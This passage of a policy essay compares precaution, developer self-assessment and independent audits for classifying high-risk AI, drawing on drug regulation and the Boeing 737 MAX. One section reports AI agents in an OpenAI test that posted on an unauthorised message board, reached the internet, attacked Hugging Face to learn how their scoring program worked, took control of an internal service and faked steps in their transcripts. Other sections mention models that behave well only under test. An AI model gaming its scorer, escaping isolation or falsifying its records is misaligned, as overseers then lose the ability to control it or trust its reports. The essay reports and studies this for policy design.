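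The calculation covers only the kind of failure the testers thought of, and only if the tests resemble real use. MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any list of feared scenarios will be incomplete, because a system that surpasses people may cause harm in ways nobody could expect.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore fall back on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and they might favour some companies over others. Companies would carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval".

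A similar failure occurred in military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, largely because the people who prepared and checked it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

A defender of the precautionary rule could answer that if nobody can make the case, the developer has not met its burden and the model stays under the stricter rules. This is a good answer in principle, but Westover predicts that reviewers would not hold to it. He may be right when the alternative is to halt a company's main product. He is less likely to be right about designation, where rejecting a developer's argument only confirms a label and its duties. He does not want to make things easier for developers. He thinks the evidence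 already shows that AI development at full speed is unsafe, and he would prefer direct limits, such as a six-month wait before companies may use new models for AI research.

### Which risks count as credible

Critics also object that a determined official can make almost any risk sound credible. Mondaq's *And You Thought Tariff Based Trade Barriers Were a Curse* presents *Pfizer* as an example of regulators following public opinion instead of science. The Council overruled its own scientific committee in that case, which lends the charge some support.

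*Pfizer* offers part of the remedy by requiring a risk assessment before any precaution. For AI, a legislature could require the regulator to name a route to harm and produce at least one test result that supports a step along it. The regulator would then have to publish reasoning and evidence that the developer could challenge. An official could still choose an alarming test and ignore reassuring ones, so the developer would need a chance to present the rest of the evidence.

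Precaution can also cause harm. Astra can help a hospital's defenders find security flaws before criminals do, but OpenAI warned that the model's extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work. The Clean Air Act provision in *Ethyl* addressed a similar problem by requiring the EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that the likely replacement would not endanger health as much or more. An AI regulator could ask whether strict duties on one model would push its users towards a less guarded model of similar ability, and publish its answer with the designation.

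### What the burden costs a small developer

Large companies can pay for all this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Costs like this grow with use, so they are roughly proportional for large and small developers. Fixed costs, such as a secure test environment or a team that tries to break the safety case, weigh more on small companies, as they do under the high-risk duties for hiring tools.

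The burden need not be the same for every developer, however. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy document hosted by the testing organisation METR, sets out low-cost evaluations for a developer whose models are far behind the leading ones and reserves thorough measures for when they catch up. A small model that fails on every practice network in a basic test needs little more than what the first row of the table above lists. This lighter approach is only as reliable as the basic test, and a developer whose model is near the threshold has a reason to prefer a lax one.

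The view also need not put the same burden on every product, because it applies only to severe and irreversible harm. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants does real damage, but regulators can detect it in the records, order a correction and compensate the people affected, so they have time to prove the harm in the ordinary way.

A company that accepts the burden of proof alone may fall behind its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes an OpenAI proposal to require every leading developer to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold of ability before going further. Rivals could then no longer gain an advantage by skipping this work. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would lie and how a developer would pass the check.

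## The case for relying on the developer's own evidence

A precautionary rule requires the developer to write its own safety case, and a regulator that requires evidence of harm before acting still depends largely on the developer's tests. Supporters of self-assessment would build the law around this dependence. The developer would classify its own system and keep the evidence on file, and the regulator would later check some of the files and penalize the developer for any false ones.

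The main argument for relying on the developer's evidence is that the developer knows the most about its system. A researcher who sends the hiring tool pairs of applications can see that it ranks older people lower. The developer can also see which past decisions the tool learned from and whether last spring's update widened the gap. *Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, adds that regulators may lack the companies' technical knowledge, so a rulebook that prescribed every safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Supporters of precaution argue that the developer should bear the burden of proof because it knows more. But that knowledge doesn't guarantee that the developer's file is reliable, because a company can know the truth and not disclose it.

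Regulators also cannot test every system. Suppose employers, schools and banks in the EU use 5,000 listed systems, and a proper test of each takes one expert four weeks (both figures are invented). Testing them all would occupy about 440 experts for a year, and many of the systems would have changed by then.

Finally, a developer that signs a false statement can be punished for it. A prosecutor may find it easier to show that a company's file contradicts its internal emails than to show that its product is dangerous.

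### How self-assessment works in EU product law

A company that sells electric kettles in the EU tests them, writes a technical file, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. No official has to see the file before the kettles go on sale, though a national authority can ask for it and take an unsafe kettle off the market.

The AI Act uses the same method for most of the systems on its list. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) distinguishes two routes to conformity, "internal control" by the developer and assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for the work. The hiring tool takes the internal route. Its developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows compliance, and that its design and monitoring of the tool match that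 documentation. The outside route is mainly for biometric systems whose developers have not fully followed the official standards.

Developers also decide for themselves whether the label applies. Wesley Horion of Pinsent Masons, quoted in the firm's *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, considers this a deliberate choice to limit paperwork and avoid routine outside assessment, not a loophole. But the Commission's draft guidelines require developers to assess components that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a developer cannot split the hiring tool into a reader, a scorer and a sorter and call each harmless.

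The kettle is easier to self-assess than an AI system, however, because a detailed standard sets out what to measure and what result is acceptable. Buscemi and colleagues found no complete set of checks for the AI Act's requirements, and proposed one. Their seven checks on human oversight all concern procedures and features, such as whether a person can override the system, while five of their seven checks on robustness test how the system performs. An official can read about procedures years later, but can repeat a test only if the developer kept that version of the system.

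### What drug regulators do with company evidence

Drug companies pay for and run the trials of their own products, and regulators still rely on the results. In the United States, a company must send its trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving a new drug to people, and the FDA can stop the trial. The company later submits results for individual patients, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors visit trial sites and compare the submitted data with patients' records. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

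Fixing the plan in advance matters because a company that chooses among finished tests can mislead without lying. Suppose the hiring tool really does mark down older applicants, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing this. If the developer runs five independent tests, the chance that at least one looks clean is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

A company could file only its clean result, and every number in the file would be correct. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) notes that international guidance on drug trials makes this harder by requiring the company to specify, before the trial begins, which treatment effect it will estimate.

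| Safeguard | American drug approval | Hiring tool under the AI Act | Large general-purpose model under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator sees the test plan first | Yes | No | No |
| The regulator routinely receives the results | Yes, for individual patients | No, only on request | A report, if the developer follows the Code of Practice, and more on request |
| The regulator can check the work at its source | Yes, at trial sites | Yes, through inspections and access to data | Yes, by testing the model under certain conditions |
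| The product waits for official approval | Yes | No | No |

AI regulators therefore have many of the powers they need to inspect evidence, but they have to decide to use them, whereas the FDA receives the evidence routinely. Safeguards are uneven even in medicine. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally worked from companies' own analyses instead of reanalysing patient data. In 2007 a US government watchdog estimated that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over five years. The FDA's system works with so few inspections partly because the agency already holds the trial plans and data.

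### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the main warning against relying on a manufacturer's classification. Boeing rated a hazard using its own analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

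Aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. A major failure should be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the pilots' work. The rating was too low to require a second sensor as a backup.

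The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a familiar fault, a stabilizer moving by itself, and correct it within about four seconds. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the broken sensor that could set MCAS off, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms it causes. In both crashes, the control column shook and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

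Boeing had evidence against its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one test pilot took about four seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the hazard rating. The ten-second result appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but Boeing could find no record of sending any of them to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to. The test involved a tight turn outside ordinary airline flying, so it did not settle the rating for normal flight, but it was a good reason to doubt the four-second assumption.

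Boeing's description of MCAS also mattered. In 2013 employees planned to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called speed trim, because emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the House committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. The committee accepted that some documents Boeing gave the FAA called the function new.

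In March 2016 Boeing changed the design so that MCAS could operate at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. It repeated the pilot evaluation in a simulator and kept the rating. Later on the morning that managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

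By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose authorised employees acted on the agency's behalf. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated that too in the last few months before certification.

In the House committee's report, its Democratic staff blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing replied that it had told regulators many times about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded system in flight tests. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in the information it had received but no breach of its rules. If that is right, a company can follow the rules on self-supplied evidence and still leave the regulator without important information.

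The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the hazard assessments had not kept up with changes to MCAS and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the agency. But it considered extensive delegation safe in principle if the regulator stays closely involved.

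Supporters of self-assessment can fairly point out that Boeing's own engineers asked the right questions and that the company had the most telling result in its files, even though the FAA did not get this evidence. However, the low rating also reduced the scrutiny that might have shown it was too low. The same could happen with an AI system that its developer classifies as not high-risk, because the duties that would produce more evidence would not apply.

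### Company frameworks and the White House accord

Large AI developers already publish two kinds of evidence about themselves. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, published with a particular model, reports the results. These documents give regulators information they could not easily get otherwise, including results that embarrass the company.

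But a company controls the content and timing of its voluntary promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be a sensible response to competition, but a regulator could not treat the framework as a fixed standard.

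On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed itself to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical threats.
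2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also doesn't choose a common auditor or prescribe a test method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with a June 2026 presidential order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release.

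The accord would help a regulator less than its third layer suggests. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control that works as designed could pass. The auditor's report goes to the company's board, with no commitment to send it to the government or publish it. A regulator classifying a model by its abilities needs to know what the model can do, but the audit mainly concerns how well the company monitors it.

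Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a column for Fortune, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer, but the accord does leave the question open. The accord still has some value, because the companies have agreed in public that their own assurances need an outside check, and they acknowledge in its text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

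### What would make self-assessment reliable

The 737 MAX and the drug rules point to four conditions, and AI law meets each of them only in part.

**A duty to update.** In December 2020 Congress required makers of large passenger aircraft to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including on systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's command. Aviation rules for the software tools used in certification are stricter still about change. As Zietsman explains, a changed tool must qualify again, and if only its surroundings change, the company has to show that the old approval still applies. (Zietsman is promoting a framework of his own for AI documents, but this part of his account describes existing aviation practice.)

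Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 6 is weaker because it does not expressly require a developer who claims an exemption to revisit its written reasons. Suppose the hiring tool at first translates applications, and an update two years later lets it rank them. The tool is now high-risk, but the developer's written reasons for the exemption may still look complete. A rule ending the exemption whenever the tool gains a new function would fix this.

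The regulator needs the underlying records as well as the developer's summary. For a general-purpose model, useful records would include every attempt at a dangerous task, the time and tools the testers had, and the tests they abandoned. These would show that a test was weak even if the developer had described it accurately. National authorities can already demand the hiring tool's training and test data, but that power is of little use if the developer may discard unfavourable runs before anyone asks.

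**Penalties that exceed the gain.** If a developer saves $G$ by a false classification, faces a fine of $F$, and has a probability $p$ of being caught, the fine deters it only if

$$pF > G.$$

In the earlier hypothetical, complying with the high-risk duties costs €200,000. The AI Act's maximum fine for breaching them is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A developer with a turnover of €1 billion risks a €30 million fine, so even a 1% chance of the full fine outweighs the €200,000 saved by not complying. A developer with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000, which is less than it saves even if it is certain to be caught. Only an order to stop selling the tool is likely to deter the smaller developer.

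The gain from a dishonest report may be much larger for a general-purpose model. A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' sales. If a developer expected an honest report to delay a major release and cost it more than that, the fine alone would not deter it from misreporting. It would also need to fear losing the right to sell the model.

Developers' evidence is more reliable when it has a real chance of being checked. The US Internal Revenue Service has estimated that Americans misreport about 1% of wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income with little or no outside record. If an authority examines 5% of files at random each year, a false file has a 77% chance of going unexamined for five years, since $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$.

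An authority can improve its odds of finding misclassified systems without examining more files by starting with suspicious ones, such as a tool advertised as choosing the best candidates but registered as a preparatory aid. It still needs some random checks, because a careful developer will keep its advertising consistent with its file. The AI Office could examine every general-purpose model above the compute threshold if it has staff who can tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

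## The case for requiring independent verification

An authority that examines 5% of the files each year still depends on what developers chose to write in them. Supporters of independent verification think a regulator should read the file but give little weight to a developer's claim that its system is not high-risk until someone independent of the developer has checked the claim. The hiring tool's developer could still claim that the tool only prepares applications for a recruiter, and a general-purpose model's developer could submit low test scores, but neither would avoid the high-risk designation on that evidence alone.

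Companies already have outside auditors check the accounts they prepare. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want something similar for the leading AI developers, with auditors who see confidential information and verify the company's safety claims. They doubt that publishing more could replace audits, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they would gain from a rule requiring such assessments.

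Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a looser outside check in 2025, modelled on software security. Anyone who found a flaw in a general-purpose model could report it on a standard form, developers would promise not to punish people who tested in good faith, and a shared channel would pass the report to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. Many speakers at a 2024 workshop also wanted legal protection for outside testers, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Volunteers will try tests that auditors' contracts don't cover, but they can usually test only released products, so their reports come too late to inform a decision made before release.

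### What an evaluator can learn at each level of access

An outside check is only as good as the evaluator's access, and the right amount depends on the claim.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product responds to the requests the evaluator tries | Abilities that the safeguards conceal |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do for someone who gets past its refusals | Abilities that ordinary requests don't bring out |
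| Model internals | Whether further training or direct changes to the model bring out suppressed abilities | How the company trained and tested the model, and how it uses it |
| Company records, systems and staff | Which tests the company ran or abandoned, what the model does inside the company, and whether its monitoring works | Anything that nobody recorded or will talk about |

For the hiring tool, a customer's account may be enough. Suppose an evaluator submits 400 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and the tool ranks the younger applicant higher in 230 of them. A tool that ignored age would do so in about 200, with a standard deviation of

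$$\sqrt{400\times 0.5\times 0.5}=10,$$

so the result is three standard deviations from what chance would produce. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this "black-box" access, in which the evaluator sees only a system's outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. Its advantage over documents is that the evaluator observes the actual system.

Black-box access is much less informative about a general-purpose model. Most later proposals build on the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). An evaluator with access to the model's internals can search systematically for inputs that get past its refusals, instead of guessing, and can retrain it briefly to see whether a suppressed ability returns. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares testing without such access to doing biology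 without a microscope.

Access matters especially for the EU's systemic-risk label, which depends on what a model can do. An evaluator who uses only the public version may mistake a refusal for an inability. To check a developer's claim that its model is too weak for the label, the evaluator needs at least a version without safeguards, and preferably enough access to try to get better performance from the model than the developer did.

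Verifying some claims also requires evidence of how the company developed the model. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are secretly working against their developers, therefore wants outsiders to examine training as well as the finished model, including the intermediate versions, the behaviour that training rewarded, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to offer such assessments itself, but its reasoning applies regardless of who conducts them.

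Brundage and colleagues use these differences to define four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company. They could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, the best of current practice, for leading developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They concede that nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth. A regulator that insisted on proof against deliberate deception therefore could not yet accept any developer's evidence, so the law would have to specify a level that evaluators can achieve.

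### Who counts as independent

The European Commission's AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an evaluator should know the field of risk, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office describes its views as provisional.

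Brundage and colleagues would add three safeguards: public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. Apollo's own policy is to recuse anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating.

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire shows why the financial criterion matters. In November 2026, OpenAI engaged Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, as one of four embedded assessors. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Goodfire may do excellent work, but a regulator should hesitate to treat a company that OpenAI might buy as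 an independent check.

An independent evaluator can also fail by looking at too little. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recommend Germany's TÜV inspection associations as a model for AI. But one of their successors, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never examined the business records. In 2010 French officials discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or inspect business records, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. An AI law that copied this model would need to include those duties.

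### Audit laws and company pledges

The AI Act's Code of Practice expects developers to have independent evaluators assess general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European think tank interface had argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a developer searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. The final Code contains a similar exemption. But these provisions apply only once a model is classified as posing systemic risk. A developer can rely entirely on its own tests when it contests that classification under Article 52, or when it claims that a hiring tool qualifies for the exception from high-risk status. Supporters of independent verification would require an outside check at this earlier stage.

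Illinois has gone further than the EU on regular audits. Its SB 315 (2026) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The developer chooses the auditor. A compliance audit can show that a company keeps the promises in its framework, but it need not show whether those promises are adequate or how dangerous the model is.

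Companies have also promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give outsiders access like that of an employee. Charnock and colleagues note that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors. They propose giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar work, having them publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and letting companies redact secrets but not unfavourable findings.

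The promises left much to be negotiated. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information and did not seek to approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

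OpenAI signed its first four agreements with evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The testing organisation METR will study misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest yet of its kind. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers their main job.

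The AI Office has begun work on the same questions. In late November it invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, which the European Commission's *Call for participants* defines as employee-like access for qualified outsiders over an extended period. The AI Office wants advice on who should grade the evaluators, what they should see, how long a developer may delay a report, and whether the report should disclose what the developer removed. It has not yet set binding rules on these points.

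### What outsiders found after the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face allows a comparison between a developer's account and an outside one, because both appeared on 26 August. OpenAI had been testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. It later asked METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

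According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some of the tasks in the agents' test were impossible by mistake, so agents had been looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal the answers.

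About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined also contained steps that agents had faked, all on a small scale. An honest developer can therefore give a regulator complete logs and still mislead it if the AI system has tampered with them.

The investigators also had to find out whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and they substantially revised their report. Other auditors could do the same check by sampling one set of a developer's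 records and seeing whether another set accounts for the sample.

OpenAI's technical report covers events that METR had agreed to leave out. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, and OpenAI took it offline. Cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity from the new attack only on 19 July, six days after the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face had ended.

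OpenAI itself supplied the facts most damaging to it, which helps the case for relying on developers. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI knew that METR and Redwood would also publish a report, so the episode is weak evidence of what a company would volunteer in private. METR did not verify OpenAI's chronology, and CrowdStrike, the security company that validated OpenAI's main findings, was hired by OpenAI to do so.

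The outside investigation also had serious limits. METR could not run the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and could not search OpenAI's systems directly. Its small team had to rely on error-prone AI agents for much of the reading. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR thinks a full inquiry into an incident's causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

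The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. A check made only when a product goes on sale would miss it.

### Why an outsider's test can disagree with the developer's

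Suppose that, after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a developer builds traps modelled on it to test whether a model will attack systems outside its task. The old model attacks in half of the traps and the new one in none. An outside evaluator then tests both models in a different simulated network, where the new model attacks systems outside its task in 30 of 100 runs and the old one in 5. These figures are invented.

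Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But a regulator that saw only the developer's figures would have concluded that the new model was much safer than the old one.

A developer tends to test for failures it already knows about, and it may have trained the new model to avoid them. An outsider who designs a different test can therefore find failures the developer missed, even when the developer is honest and competent.

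### Evaluators depend on developers for money and access

The usual warning about auditors who depend on their clients for income is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, so losing the client would have been expensive. AI evaluators are mostly small nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), so a single contract may matter even more to them.

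METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It still felt pressure. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected its judgement when it drafted and edited the report and negotiated the redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to avoid offending it, and NPR found the same imbalance among evaluators generally in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

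Employees can feel this pressure too. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, staff who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

Better rules for choosing and paying auditors can make audits more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to have pollution audits, and each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went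 on to pollute less.

A regulator could do the same for hiring tools by charging developers a fee and assigning evaluators from an approved list. This would be harder for the most advanced models, because few evaluators have the skills and developers would have to trust them with valuable secrets. The result also may not fully apply to tests whose design is a matter of judgement, because it concerns pollution, which an inspector can measure again.

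### Scarce evaluators and valuable secrets

The shortage of evaluators is a more serious obstacle for the listed uses than for general-purpose models, because there are many more systems to check. But the regulator could require outside checks of classification only for developers that claim their listed system is not high-risk, since they have the most to gain from a false claim. If 500 developers a year made that claim and each claim took an evaluator a week to check (both figures are invented), the work would occupy about 11 full-time evaluators.

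If there were still too few evaluators, some harmless systems would keep the label while their developers waited for one. Exempting developers that cannot find an evaluator would avoid this, but it would give them a reason not to search hard. A regulator could reduce the problem by finding the evaluator itself and provisionally lifting the label if it failed to find one in time, at least for systems whose harms can be detected and corrected.

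Companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. According to Reuters, measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure would worsen the shortage of evaluators and deprive regulators of the comparisons between companies that an evaluator with several clients can make.

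Safety evidence can also contain company secrets. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and had METR paraphrase others. A regulator deciding on a designation could receive the full report in confidence while the public gets a redacted one, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases. Companies and evaluators argue mostly about publication, so a duty to give the regulator the unredacted report would settle the part of the dispute that matters most for classification.

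### When an outside test is weaker than the developer's own

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A developer's own team may have months with the model and know its quirks. If an outsider's hurried test finds nothing, the tester's independence does not make up for how little testing was done.

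Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A hurried outside test would miss the ability 60% of the time, and a thorough one would miss it 20% of the time. If neither test raises false alarms, the chance that the ability is present after a clean result from the hurried test is

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.6}{0.3\times 0.6+0.7}\approx 0.20,$$

compared with about 0.08 after a clean result from the thorough test. But if the hurried test does find the ability, the question is settled. A regulator should therefore act on an outsider's discovery of danger even if the test was short, and should ask how much access and time the evaluator had before it accepts a clean result.

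An independent evaluator working at the company could specify the test, watch the developer's engineers run it on their own equipment, and read the full logs, including those of abandoned attempts. The evaluator could then decide what to look for while using the developer's resources, rather than having to trust the developer's test or run a worse one. The evaluator would still depend on the engineers' effort, but that effort is easier to judge on site than from a summary.

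Under the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to argue against the systemic-risk label, and hardly any evaluator could sign a contract, get access and finish a serious test in that time. Legislators could let the developer file its claim within the two weeks and add the evaluator's report some months later. The model would still be regulated in the meantime, because the label stays in place while the Commission considers the arguments.

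## Whether test results predict harm after release

An evaluator with months of access and the developer's own equipment can learn how a model behaves in tests, but a regulator has to infer from those results whether the model will harm anyone after release. Some people think this inference is good enough to justify designating a model as high-risk, while others would wait for evidence of harm because they think the inference is wrong too often.

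The inference runs from a test score to an ability, from the ability to its use by real people, and from that use to harm. For the general-purpose model that might help intruders attack hospitals, it looks like this:

| Inference | Example | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| From score to ability | The model broke into 14 of 20 practice networks, so it can break into similar real ones | It exploited a mistake in the test, or its training data contained the answers |
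| From ability to use | Criminals will use it to break into a hospital | They lack the skill to direct it, the safeguards stop them, or their older tools work just as well |
| From use to harm | The intrusion will hurt patients | Staff notice the intruders, or the hospital restores its records from a backup |

Suppose the regulator is 90% sure that the score reflects a real ability, sees a 40% chance that criminals would turn it on a hospital, and sees a 25% chance that the attack would harm patients. The chance of harm by this route is

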